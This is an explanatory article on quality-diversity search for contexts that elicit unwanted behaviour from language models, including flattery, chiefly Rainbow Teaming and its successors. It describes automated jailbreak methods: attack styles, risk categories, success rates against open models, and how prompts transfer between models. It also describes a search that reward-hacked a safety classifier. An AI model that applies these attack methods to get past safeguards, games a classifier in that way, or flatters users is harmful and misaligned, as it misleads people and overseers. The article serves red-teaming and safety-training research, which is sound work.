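# Quality-diversity search for the contexts that elicit a behaviour from an AI model

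## What is quality-diversity search, and why look for many eliciting contexts instead of one?

Quality-diversity search methods return a collection of good solutions, each of a different kind, rather than only the single best one. They come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that develops solutions to a problem by copying, altering and selecting them. Early applications were simulated creatures and walking robots. Since 2024, AI safety researchers have also used these methods to find situations in which a language model does something its developers do not want.

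Suppose a developer wants to know when a chat model flatters its users by praising work that does not deserve it. The model under study is the target. The context is everything the target receives before it answers: the prompt, the system prompt, any persona or assigned goal, and the conversation so far. An attacker, usually another language model, writes candidate contexts, such as a message from a user who shares a mediocre poem. A judge, usually also a model, decides whether the target's response is flattery.

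Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same context can produce praise one time and honest criticism the next. A context's elicitation rate is the probability that a new response from the target shows the behaviour. If the judge marks 12 of 20 responses to the poem as flattering, the estimated elicitation rate is 0.60.

A worst-case search looks for the one context where the behaviour occurs at the highest rate. For flattery, it might find a user who has written a poem for a dying grandmother, with a rate of 0.95. The developer then knows that the target can flatter almost every time, but not whether it also flatters business plans, or whether it flatters nervous users more than boastful ones. If she wants to train the behaviour away, she has only one example. A quality-diversity search would give her the highest-rate context found for each combination of topic and user.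 *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to attacks on language models, for both diagnosis and training data. The map from a quality-diversity search may also be evidence about the target's disposition, meaning its tendency to flatter under certain conditions, though that inference needs a separate argument.

### The problem in symbols

Let X be the set of all possible contexts, and let the fitness f(x) be the score that the search tries to raise, here the elicitation rate of context x. A worst-case search looks for

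x* = the x in X that maximises f(x).

Quality-diversity search adds a second function, the descriptor d(x), which lists the features by which to file a context. For the message about the poem, d(x) might be (poem, neutral user). As Samvelyan and colleagues state the problem, the task is then:

for each descriptor value z, find the x with d(x) = z that maximises f(x).

Every context has some descriptor value, so a perfect answer to the second problem includes the answer to the first, x*, which is the best of all the winners. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) call methods of this kind "illumination algorithms" and point out that any of them can also serve as an optimiser. The two aims compete when the number of trials is limited, because a trial used on business plans can't also be used on poems.

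*Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes a search in which the experimenter divides the whole space of behaviours into niches and the algorithm maximises quality within each one. All niches count equally, which distinguishes this approach from two older ones that also return several solutions. Multimodal optimisation collects the local peaks of the fitness function and so favours regions where fitness is high. Multi-objective optimisation collects the best trade-offs between a few goals. Neither would search a topic where the target hardly ever flatters, whereas a quality-diversity search gives that topic the same weight as any other, and even a low score there is a useful result.

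Running a worst-case search many times from different random starts and pooling the winners can miss whole kinds of solution. Mouret and Clune give an example with simulated soft robots. In an earlier study by Cheney and colleagues, the variety came only from separate runs, because each run settled on one design and then explored its near relatives. The researchers also tried many settings to make the search use a stiff, bone-like material, but it rarely did. Adding a reward for bone would have meant guessing how much bone was useful. When Mouret and Clune instead made the proportion of bone an axis of the map, a single run returned the fastest robot it could find at each level, from a quick two-legged robot like a rabbit to a slow one like a turtle with a massive shell.

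### How MAP-Elites works

That experiment used MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), the algorithm that most of the later work on language models builds on.

1. The user chooses a fitness measure and a few features, and cuts each feature into intervals or categories. The combinations form a grid of cells, which is the archive.
2. The algorithm generates a batch of random solutions, measures the fitness and features of each, and puts each in its cell. Where two land in the same cell, the fitter one stays. The occupant of a cell is its elite.
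3. The algorithm picks an elite at random, with no preference for fit ones, and makes an altered copy of it. The alteration may be a random change (a mutation) or a mixture with another elite (a crossover).
4. It measures the fitness and features of the copy. Only at this point does it know which cell the copy belongs to.
5. If that cell is empty, the copy moves in. If the cell has an elite, the copy replaces it only when the copy has higher fitness. Otherwise the algorithm throws the copy away.
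6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

Step 5 compares the copy only with the solution already in the same cell, not with its parent or the best solution in the archive.

A small grid for the flattery example shows what follows from this. One axis is the kind of work the user shares, the other is the user's manner. The fitness values are invented, and each stands for the share of 20 responses that the judge marked as flattering. After the initial batch, four of the nine cells hold a context:

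| | Neutral user | Nervous user | Boastful user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 0.60 | empty | empty |
| Business plan | 0.30 | empty | 0.20 |
| Maths proof | empty | 0.40 | empty |

In iteration 1, the algorithm picks the context with a neutral user and a business plan, which has a fitness of 0.30. The attacker rewrites the message so that the user is nervous about presenting the plan tomorrow. The new context belongs in the cell for business plans and nervous users. The target flatters in 3 of 20 responses, which gives the context a fitness of 0.15, half that of its parent. The algorithm keeps it because the cell was empty.

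In iteration 2, the algorithm picks the boastful user with a business plan, which scored 0.20. The attacker swaps the plan for a poem and drops the boasting. The new context scores 0.50, but the algorithm discards it because the elite in the cell for poems and neutral users has a score of 0.60.

In iteration 3, the algorithm picks the context with a nervous user and a business plan, which has the lowest score of any elite in the archive, 0.15. The attacker keeps the user nervous but replaces the plan with a pupil's first attempt at a geometry proof. The target flatters in 16 of 20 responses, so the new context scores 0.80 and replaces the old elite, which scored 0.40, in the cell for maths proofs and nervous users.

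| | Neutral user | Nervous user | Boastful user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 0.60 | empty | empty |
| Business plan | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Maths proof | empty | 0.80 | empty |

The best context in the archive now descends from the one that used to be the worst. A search that kept only the best context so far would have kept the poem at 0.60 and dropped the nervous entrepreneur immediately, though it might still have found the anxious pupil by another route. The numbers are made up, so they show only that the worst context can lead to the best one.

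### Coverage and QD-score

Coverage and QD-score summarise an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a context, whatever its fitness. In the example it rises from 4/9 (44%) to 5/9 (56%). The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues use to compare algorithms, is the sum of the fitness values over all filled cells. It starts at 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 1.50. Iteration 1 adds 0.15, iteration 2 adds nothing, and iteration 3 adds 0.40, the difference in fitness between the new elite and the old one, so the final score is 2.05.

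We can learn little about the target from coverage alone. An attacker could fill all nine cells with contexts that never produce flattery, which would give a coverage of 100% and a QD-score of zero. Researchers can also define the denominator in different ways. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, since some combinations of height and weight may be impossible for a robot. They estimate that number by counting the cells that any run of any algorithm in their study filled, so the coverage of one method depends on which other methods they ran.

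The QD-score does not show how the fitness is spread across contexts. A total of 2.05 could come from two contexts that almost always work and little else, or from nine that each work a little under a quarter of the time. Dividing the grid more finely also raises the score, because more cells contribute to the sum, so two QD-scores are comparable only if they use the same grid and fitness measure. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed a continuous version of the score that does not use artificial cells.

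### Novelty search, and why aiming at the goal can fail

The idea that a poor solution may be worth keeping is older than MAP-Elites. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied problems they call deceptive, in which higher fitness leads the search away from the goal. Their example is the woven finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart doesn't work and you have to push them further in first. The intermediate states that a search must pass through are called stepping stones, and they may score low on a fitness function that measures closeness to the goal. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation supervised by Stanley, adds that stepping stones often do not resemble the final objective, so they can't be identified in advance by their similarity to it.

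Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to drop the objective altogether. Novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the space of behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours. These come from the current population and from a permanent archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. A candidate in a crowded region scores low, and one in an empty region scores high even if its behaviour is useless.

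They tested this on simulated robots, each steered by a small neural network, in two mazes with dead ends that run close to the exit. Fitness search rewarded robots for finishing near the exit. Novelty search rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before, and used the exit only to decide when to stop. On the easier maze both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and fitness search about 56,000. On the harder maze novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for fitness search and 4 for random selection.

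In the same paper, Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls so that robots could wander off into open space. Novelty search then reached the exit in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for fitness-based search, and the difference was not significant. Robots now had endless ways to finish somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Text is much more like the open space than the closed maze, because an attacker can produce new messages forever and nearly all of them will have nothing to do with flattery. Novelty alone is therefore a poor guide to eliciting contexts, and a search also needs a measure of quality and a limit on which differences count.

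In further runs on the closed maze, Lehman and Stanley overlaid the maze with a grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Even with only 16 squares, the search worked far better than fitness, though it took about three times as long as before. When they instead treated robots that finished at the same distance from the exit as identical, success fell to 11 of 40 runs. Robots at the same distance can be in quite different parts of the maze, so treating them as identical loses stepping stones. A descriptor used to bound the search can apparently be coarse, as long as it separates candidates that lead to different places.

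Lehman and Stanley soon brought quality back into the search. In other work from 2011, they combined novelty with local competition, in which a candidate competes on performance only with others that behave similarly, because it makes little sense to compare very different candidates. MAP-Elites keeps that principle but replaces the neighbour calculations with a grid, so the algorithm only has to look up the current occupant of the candidate's cell.

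### How good is the evidence that stepping stones help?

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with other methods on two simulated problems. The first involved small neural networks that recognise patterns. Over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition and random sampling on every measure, including the quality of the single best network, even though it was not aiming for a single best. The second problem involved soft robots. MAP-Elites covered much more of the grid than the two other methods tested, but its best robot was not significantly better than theirs. Within the cells that each method filled, its robots fell further short of the best known robot for the cell, probably because it spread its trials over far more cells.

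Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of elites in the neural-network problem. Most elites had a parent from a nearby part of the map, and none in their sample had a parent from more than halfway across it. But the four complete lineages they followed passed through many distant regions, as we would expect if elites in one region serve as stepping stones to another. A more direct test, which they cite from Nguyen and colleagues, found that MAP-Elites produced better solutions in each cell than separate searches for each cell did.

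This evidence is only suggestive, because Mouret and Clune published their paper as a draft with some runs unfinished and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about the algorithm's performance. The benefit also may not carry over from robots to prompts. For that to happen, a context that elicits flattery about poems must be a good starting point for finding one that elicits flattery about business plans. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) gives a general reason to expect something similar. High performers of different types tend to have a lot in common, so the elites of all cells probably lie close together in the search space even though their behaviours are spread out. With prompts, the equivalent would be a shared ingredient that works across topics, such as a user who seems fragile. Whether such ingredients exist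 needs to be tested on each target.

Vassiliades and Mouret also say that the main practical drawback of MAP-Elites is that it needs a great many evaluations. The soft-robot runs used 1,400 batches of 1,024 candidates, more than 1.4 million simulated robots, for a grid of 16,384 cells. With a language model, one fitness value based on 20 responses takes 20 calls to the target and 20 to the judge, so grids for prompts have to be far smaller or the fitness estimates rougher.

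### In what sense a fixed grid is open-ended

Papers in this field often describe their searches as open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the term a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t tries to predict a later one, from time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's prediction error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

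- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with a higher expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something less predictable is always still to come.
- **Learnability.** For every T, and any t < t′ < T, the longer history gives a lower expected error, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying the past helps.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because an observer soon learns the distribution of the noise and then has nothing left to learn. Switching the television between unrelated random channels may surprise the observer each time, but it fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The definition depends on the observer, and a system may satisfy it only up to some time horizon, in which case Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended. One of their examples is POET, a program that uses a quality-diversity algorithm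 to evolve obstacle courses together with the agents that run them. It will stop being open-ended once its agents can handle every terrain its settings allow.

MAP-Elites on a fixed grid can be open-ended only in this finite sense. Mouret and Clune concede that the algorithm cannot exhibit open-ended evolution, because it never adds a new type of cell. In the flattery grid, with 20 responses per context, fitness can take 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and each new elite must score strictly higher than the last. A cell can therefore accept at most 21 contexts, and the whole grid at most 189, after which the archive stops changing. Until then, the search may well find contexts that surprise the developer. But if the target flatters most when users share photographs of their cooking, and the grid has no row for that, the search cannot add one.

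An open-ended search is not necessarily thorough. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that kept discovering strategies new to human experts, among their examples of open-ended systems. Yet other researchers later beat reimplementations of its successor, AlphaZero, using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A grid offers some protection against missing such weaknesses because its empty cells are visible, but only along the axes someone chose to include.

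## How does Rainbow Teaming work, and what did it find?

Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites to text by using language models for the main steps of the loop. One model, the mutator, acts as the attacker by rewriting old prompts into new ones. The target model responds to them, and a judge model decides which of two responses is worse. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted varied prompts, and they also expected quality-diversity search to find new attacks faster. They thought a prompt that works for one kind of harm would often work for another after small changes, so earlier prompts could serve as stepping stones to new ones.

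Rainbow Teaming has a forerunner in MADRID, an archive search for situations in which TiZero, a strong program for playing simulated football, makes mistakes. Samvelyan (2024) describes MADRID in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. The archive divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. For each cell, MADRID searched for the starting position where TiZero did worst compared with another program playing from the same position. It found positions where TiZero passed to clearly offside teammates, shot into its own goal, or let a slow-running opponent past three defenders. In about 90% of the positions, the program that did better was nominally weaker than TiZero. Rainbow Teaming searches over kinds of prompt instead of positions on the pitch.

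### One iteration in order

For the safety experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues built an archive with ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, on one axis and ten attack styles, such as slang, role play and misspellings, on the other. The loop is easier to follow on the flattery grid, which has kinds of work on one axis and kinds of user on the other.

Each iteration, the algorithm first draws a parent at random, with every elite equally likely, as in MAP-Elites. Suppose it draws the message from a neutral user about a business plan.

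The algorithm then chooses which cell the new prompt should fill, such as maths proofs from boastful users, before generating the prompt. MAP-Elites instead makes an altered copy first and then measures which cell it belongs in. Samvelyan and colleagues had three reasons for choosing the cell first. It removes the need for a classifier to sort prompts into cells, which can make mistakes. The mutator might otherwise neglect whole categories. The algorithm can also favour cells where the current elite is weak, so it spends fewer trials on cells that already hold an effective prompt.

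The bias towards weak cells depends on a fitness value F(z) for each cell z. In the safety experiments, this is the probability, according to a safety classifier called Llama Guard, that the response stored in the cell is unsafe. The published pseudocode gives the chance of choosing cell z as

p(z) ∝ e^(F(z)/t), with t = 0.1.

As printed, the formula favours cells with high fitness. It would select a cell with a fitness of 0.9 about 1,100 (e⁷) times as often as one with a fitness of 0.2. But the comment on the same line and the main text both say that the search favours low fitness, so the exponent is presumably missing a minus sign. Anyone who copies the formula as printed will use nearly all the budget on cells that are already solved.

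The mutator rewrites the parent once for each axis. In the example, it first replaces the business plan with a maths proof and then makes the user boastful. In the safety experiments, Llama 2 70B did both rewrites using a few examples, and the authors wrote separate examples for each attack style.

Next, the algorithm compares the new prompt with its parent and discards it if the wording is too similar. It measures similarity with BLEU, a machine-translation score based on overlapping word sequences, and the cut-off is 0.6. This filter is meant to stop one effective sentence from spreading across the grid with only the topic changed. It removed about 24% of new prompts, according to a February 2024 draft of the paper.

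The algorithm sends each prompt that passes the filter to the target, which responds once. If the destination cell is empty, the algorithm stores the prompt there. Otherwise the judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares the new response with the one stored with the current elite and picks the more harmful, without seeing either prompt. Judge models can favour a response because of its position, so the algorithm runs the comparison twice in each order and uses the majority result. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the elite.

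Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell in advance, but nothing in the loop checks that the new prompt belongs there. In the safety experiments, Llama Guard partly checks this afterwards. It counts an attack as successful only if the response violates the risk category of its cell, so instructions for hacking a laptop don't count under self-harm. Neither of the two automatic evaluators checks the attack style, so a prompt in the slang column may contain very little slang.

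### Why the judge compares instead of scoring

MAP-Elites uses its fitness score to choose elites. Rainbow Teaming uses its score only to choose which cells to target, and chooses elites by pairwise comparison. Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, Zheng and colleagues had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Second, a score with a fixed scale has a maximum, so once an elite reaches 1.0, its cell stops improving even if far more harmful responses are possible.

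The researchers tested the use of a judge by removing it and replacing an existing prompt whenever Llama Guard gave the new prompt's response a higher probability of being unsafe. This version did better than the original according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which was not used in the search. They call this reward hacking, because the search found prompts that scored highly on the classifier without producing responses as harmful as the scores implied. They also considered the prompts lower in quality. Once the scores reached their maximum, this version rarely updated the archive, whereas the version with the judge kept replacing elites.

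Samvelyan and colleagues take those continuing updates as a sign of continuing improvement. The updates are weaker evidence than the GPT-4 result, because an inconsistent judge would also keep replacing elites, sometimes with prompts that are no better. Comparing two responses also doesn't measure how harmful either one is. The winning response in a cell may be a refusal that is only milder than the one it beat, so Samvelyan and colleagues needed separate evaluators to measure attack success.

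### What the search found on the models of 2024

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search for 2,000 iterations, three times for each target. GPT-4 classified about 92% of the 100 prompts in the final archives as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% as successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, which are also open models. Larger models were not much safer, as the success rate was at least 90% on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat.

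These figures are the share of cells in which the search eventually found a prompt that worked, which is much higher than the chance that a single attempt works. Samvelyan and colleagues give the number of prompts per iteration as 16 in their compute analysis and 32 in their list of settings, so one run produced either 32,000 or 64,000 candidates for 100 cells, an average of 320 or 640 per cell. Each iteration took two batched calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, for a total of 14,000 calls per run. A run typically lasted about two days, and the team had between 128 and 256 high-end GPUs during the project.

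The figures also differ from elicitation rates. A prompt can win its cell with one harmful response, even if the target would refuse it most of the time. The February 2024 draft of Rainbow Teaming reports a retest of archived prompts on the same targets. Success was slightly lower, even though a prompt counted as successful if any of four responses was unsafe. Under this lenient standard, a prompt with an elicitation rate of p passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so one that works only 35% of the time passes in 82% of tests. An archive with 92% success may therefore contain many prompts that the target usually refuses.

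Attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded less often when the model had a system prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate was 92% without a system prompt, 82% with a short prompt asking the model to be helpful, and 51% with Llama 2's original system prompt, which stresses safety. With Llama Guard as the judge, the rate fell less, from 95% to 93% and 74% respectively. Meta had already withdrawn the original prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. A map made without a system prompt can therefore be misleading about the same model in a product that uses one.

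To check the automatic evaluators, four of the authors labelled 100 responses by hand. They agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time, so they treated both models as adequate substitutes for human evaluators. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because the human annotators marked 70% of the responses as unsafe on average, and two people who did so at random would agree 58% of the time. GPT-4 marked 66% of the responses as unsafe and Llama Guard marked 77%, so small differences between archives could come from the evaluator alone.

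### Do stepping stones work for prompts?

The evidence from robots and simulated neural networks did not settle whether a good prompt for one cell is a useful starting point for another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this on Llama 2-chat 7B with two reduced versions of their method. The first ignored the archive and wrote each new prompt from scratch, based on the risk category. The second mutated existing elites but never moved them to another cell, so each cell had its own search. Both had lower success than the full method, so it helps to build on earlier prompts and to borrow them from other cells.

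Another test searched for trivia questions that the target answers wrongly. The archive had 400 cells, one for each combination of ten topics, ten length ranges and four question words (who, what, when and where). The target was Llama 2-chat 7B, and the larger Llama 2-chat 70B served as an oracle. A question received a fitness of 1 if the judge rated it factual and preferred the oracle's answer. If it failed this test but its cell was empty, it was kept with a fitness of 0.1, only as a stepping stone to better questions. One successful question asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The oracle correctly answered Pequod, and the target answered USS Enterprise.

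The full method started from 256 existing trivia questions, reached a mean fitness of 0.91 and filled 97% of the cells. A version that wrote every question from scratch reached 0.79 and filled 90%. Most of its empty cells were among the short questions, and its questions repeated each other's wording more. Samvelyan and colleagues ran each version three times, and the differences were far larger than the variation between runs. The benefit therefore appeared in two quite different tasks, though both used the same mutator and the same 7B target. The scores depend on the oracle. If the target and the oracle give the same wrong answer, the archive records no failure, and if the oracle is confidently wrong, the archive may record a failure that didn't happen.

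### Other attack methods and other targets

PAIR, an earlier method by Chao and colleagues, uses a language model to refine an attack step by step for one harmful request at a time, which a person has to specify. To compare the two methods, Samvelyan and colleagues took 100 specific harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and used Rainbow Teaming to write ten prompts for each, with the same ten attack styles as before. They report that Rainbow Teaming outperformed PAIR, which shows that a grid search can target specific behaviours when they form one of its axes. If the axis uses broad categories instead, Samvelyan and colleagues consider the search unlikely to produce a prompt for a particular request. They also say that Rainbow Teaming needs far more computation than simpler methods such as PAIR, so the comparison does not show that it is more efficient.

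The authors also tested whether prompts found on one model work on another. For the February 2024 draft, they took three archives for each size of Llama 2-chat and tried the prompts on all three sizes. The table gives the share of prompts that Llama Guard judged successful in at least one of four responses.

| Model the search targeted | Tried on 7B | Tried on 13B | Tried on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
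| 7B | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 13B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 70B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Samvelyan and colleagues say that 67% of prompts transfer on average. This appears to be a relative figure, the success rate on the new model divided by the rate on the original one. The plain average of the six transfer rates is 56%. Either figure is a good reason to search on a small model first to save money and then try the results on a larger one. The result is more mixed for mapping a model's weaknesses. These three models come from the same family and had similar safety training, yet roughly half of the prompts found on the 7B model failed on each of the others, so a developer who wants to know where a model is weak still has to search that model.

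### A higher success rate from fewer kinds of attack

To find out what the similarity filter contributes, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2-chat 7B without it. Attack success rose from 0.92 to 0.99, and self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts in an archive repeat each other's wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The February 2024 draft had a similar result, with attack success rising from 0.92 to 0.98 and self-BLEU from 0.39 to 0.90.

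Without the filter, many prompts in the archive are nearly the same sentence with a different crime inserted. This happens because the same framing can fit several risk categories, such as fraud and hacking. This archive still scores better on the usual measures than the filtered one, with every cell full and almost every prompt working.

Such an archive usefully shows the developer that a single framing works for almost any kind of harm. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they want varied prompts for diagnosis and training, and a hundred near-copies are little more useful than one example for either purpose. The number of successful cells can therefore greatly overstate the number of separate weaknesses. In this experiment, only the extra measurement of wording revealed the problem.

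The filter is limited because it compares a new prompt only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can be almost identical and still fill two cells. BLEU also compares only wording, so a prompt that uses the same trick in different words passes easily, and the remaining 0.42 doesn't show how many different tricks the archive contains.

### Testing a repair on old finds

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the archives to make the target safer. They ran the search 15 times on Llama 2-chat 7B, which produced 15 archives containing 1,500 prompts in total. They used Llama 2-chat 70B to write a safe refusal for each prompt in 12 of the archives, then fine-tuned the 7B model on these pairs of prompts and refusals. They kept the other three archives, with 300 prompts, for testing.

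Before the training, about 92% of archive prompts worked on this model. Afterwards, the success rate on the held-out archives was 0.3%. Samvelyan and colleagues then ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, and the new search reached a success rate of 39%.

The figure of 0.3% shows that the training generalised to similar prompts. The held-out prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same mutator, filled the same grid and were selected because they worked against the old version of the model. The second search instead selected prompts by how the new model responded, so it could move towards whatever the training had missed.

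Repeated attempts could produce a gap of this size even without any clever adaptation. Suppose that after the training each new candidate has only a 0.15% chance of working, independently of the others. With 320 candidates for a cell, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.0015)³²⁰ ≈ 0.38.

This is only an illustration, because the real search is not a series of independent draws. But it shows that even if a model resists almost every individual prompt, a search can still find a weakness in more than a third of the cells.

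After the repair, attacks from a fresh search of the same length succeeded 39% of the time, down from 92%. Testing only on attacks from the first search would have suggested a far larger improvement, with attacks about 300 times less likely to succeed. The 39% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try many times. It may still be too low, because the second search used the same mutator and the same ten attack styles as the first, and a different attacker might find more. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between searches and training would make the model more robust still.

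A low success rate after training could also mean that the model now refuses everything. Samvelyan and colleagues checked for this with two general benchmarks and a model that scores helpfulness. In the February 2024 draft, the share of correct answers went from 22.4% to 23.0% on school mathematics problems and from 41.2% to 40.1% on a broad test of knowledge. The helpfulness score fell slightly, from 0.518 to 0.512. They attributed this drop to training on attacks alone and thought adding ordinary requests would probably prevent it.

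### When the search and the test use the same judge

In the cybersecurity experiment, the evaluator was also part of the search. The archive had ten cyberattack tactics from MITRE's public catalogue on one axis and ten ranges of prompt length on the other. The judge assessed each response separately instead of comparing two. Llama 2-chat 70B first analysed the response for malicious content, and CodeLlama 34B, a related model for programming, then made the final yes-or-no decision. This procedure followed CyberSecEval, an existing benchmark that also supplied the final success rates. Human experts then rated the results of one run.

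CyberSecEval gave a success rate of 1.00 for all four targets. The experts' rates were lower, at 0.80 for both larger models (CodeLlama 34B and Llama 2-chat 70B), 0.92 for CodeLlama 7B, and 0.94 for Llama 2-chat 7B.

A perfect score is expected here, because the search continues until the judge labels a response malicious, and the test then checks for much the same thing. Some of the successes are responses that the judge wrongly labels malicious, and a long enough search will collect them. According to the experts, they made up between 6% and 20% of the archive. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better evaluation for cybersecurity.

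The gap is widest for Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B, the two models that also did the judging. This may be because a model is worse at recognising when its own response is harmless. But these are also the two larger targets, and larger models may produce responses that look more malicious than they are. Four targets and a single rated run are too little data to separate the two explanations.

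### How developers have used it

In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan says that Rainbow Teaming helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, confirms its use in training. The safety data came mainly from people working for outside vendors. Meta added synthetic attacks to improve the data's quality and coverage, and generated them with several methods, including Rainbow Teaming, carefully written system prompts and guided changes to existing attacks. Meta did not publish how many prompts came from each method or measure the methods' separate effects, so Llama 3's safety results aren't evidence for the archive search in particular. Meta used prompts written by people for its main safety benchmarks.

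Meta's training data also included what it calls borderline prompts, which resemble attacks but deserve a helpful answer. A model learns from these to tell borderline prompts from attacks, which it could not learn from the 1,200 refusals in the earlier fine-tuning experiment. Meta found that smaller models needed a higher proportion of safety data than larger ones to become similarly safe.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) similarly ran Rainbow Teaming on a model after supervised fine-tuning, to collect attacks for the next stage, reinforcement learning. The researchers added two attack styles, gibberish and code, to the original ten, which gave them a grid of 120 cells. Each run of 1,000 steps could therefore supply at most 120 prompts, so they repeated the search until they had 800.

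## How have later archive methods changed the search?

In Rainbow Teaming, each cell holds one prompt, a judge compares responses in pairs, the mutator works from the parent alone, and people choose the axes in advance. Later methods have changed each of these decisions. Their reported success rates are often much higher than Rainbow Teaming's, but the experiments used different models, judges and amounts of computation, so it's hard to tell how much each change helped.

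### How many prompts a cell holds

When a better prompt takes over a cell in Rainbow Teaming, the search loses the old one, even if it worked in a different way. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, let each cell G[z] hold any number of prompts. A new prompt x joins if its fitness is above a threshold:

G[z] ← G[z] ∪ {x : f(x) > 0.6}.

The fitness f(x) is the probability of "unsafe" that a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, assigns to the target's response. In each iteration, the algorithm picks a parent and a destination cell at random and uses the mutator to generate 20 rewrites. It drops those that are too similar in wording, sends the rest to the target and stores every prompt that passes the threshold.

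Pairwise judging requires more comparisons when cells hold more prompts. Comparing M new prompts with m stored ones takes M × m comparisons, and m keeps growing, whereas scoring takes only M evaluations. Dang and colleagues use this difference to prove a speed-up, but their result applies to pairwise judging in cells with many prompts. In Rainbow Teaming, m is 1, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to M.

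The threshold also affects which prompts can serve as stepping stones. In the flattery example, RainbowPlus would have discarded the nervous user's business plan, the weak context that led to the best one. It keeps good runners-up that MAP-Elites would discard, but it treats all prompts above the threshold alike, so one that scores 0.61 stays in the archive and is as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.99.

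For the main test, Dang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus for 1,000 iterations on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger version of the judge, to determine which attacks succeeded. On Ministral 8B, with starting prompts from one public dataset, the success rate was 54% for Rainbow Teaming, 87% for the full RainbowPlus archive, and 96% for only the highest-scoring prompt from each RainbowPlus cell. The full RainbowPlus archives for this model held 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

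Dang and colleagues report the 10,418 prompts and the 96% success rate together in their abstract, but they measured the success rate on the reduced archive. They also used the reduced archive for the diversity score, which is based on overlap in wording, because calculating it for thousands of prompts took too much computation. The score was about the same as Rainbow Teaming's. We therefore don't know how varied the full archive is, and the roughly one hundred prompts in each cell could include many paraphrases.

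The success rates also seem to have different denominators. In Rainbow Teaming, a prompt that the target refuses can fill an empty cell and then counts as a failure. RainbowPlus admits new prompts only if its judge scores them above 0.6, so a cell where nothing works adds no failed rewrites to the total. RainbowPlus's final judge comes from the same family as its search judge and probably shares some of its errors, so it could miss the kind of reward hacking seen with Rainbow Teaming.

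Running time explains RainbowPlus's higher success rate better on some models than on others. On Gemma 2 9B, where Rainbow Teaming's success rate was at most 14%, RainbowPlus ran for 8.4 hours on average and Rainbow Teaming for 1.2. But on Llama 3.1 8B, RainbowPlus took less time (10.8 hours against 14.8) and still had a much higher success rate.

Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with nine other attack methods on HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of its rewrites worked. Across 12 models, RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1%, compared with 77.2% for the strongest rival, AutoDAN-Turbo. Nearly all of this lead comes from one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, where RainbowPlus reached 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Without that model, the lead shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points. For the ten open models, the rivals' figures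 came from earlier papers, so the gap on Llama 2 may partly reflect a different set-up.

### What guides the mutator

In Rainbow Teaming, the mutator receives no information about what has worked in the destination cell. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives each cell a memory of its last three successful changes. When a new prompt wins a place in a cell, a critic model comments on how well it elicits the intended kind of harm. The cell's memory stores the prompt and comment, replacing the oldest pair if it is full. The next time the search chooses that cell, the mutator first rewrites the parent prompt for the risk category, then uses the memory when it rewrites for the attack style.

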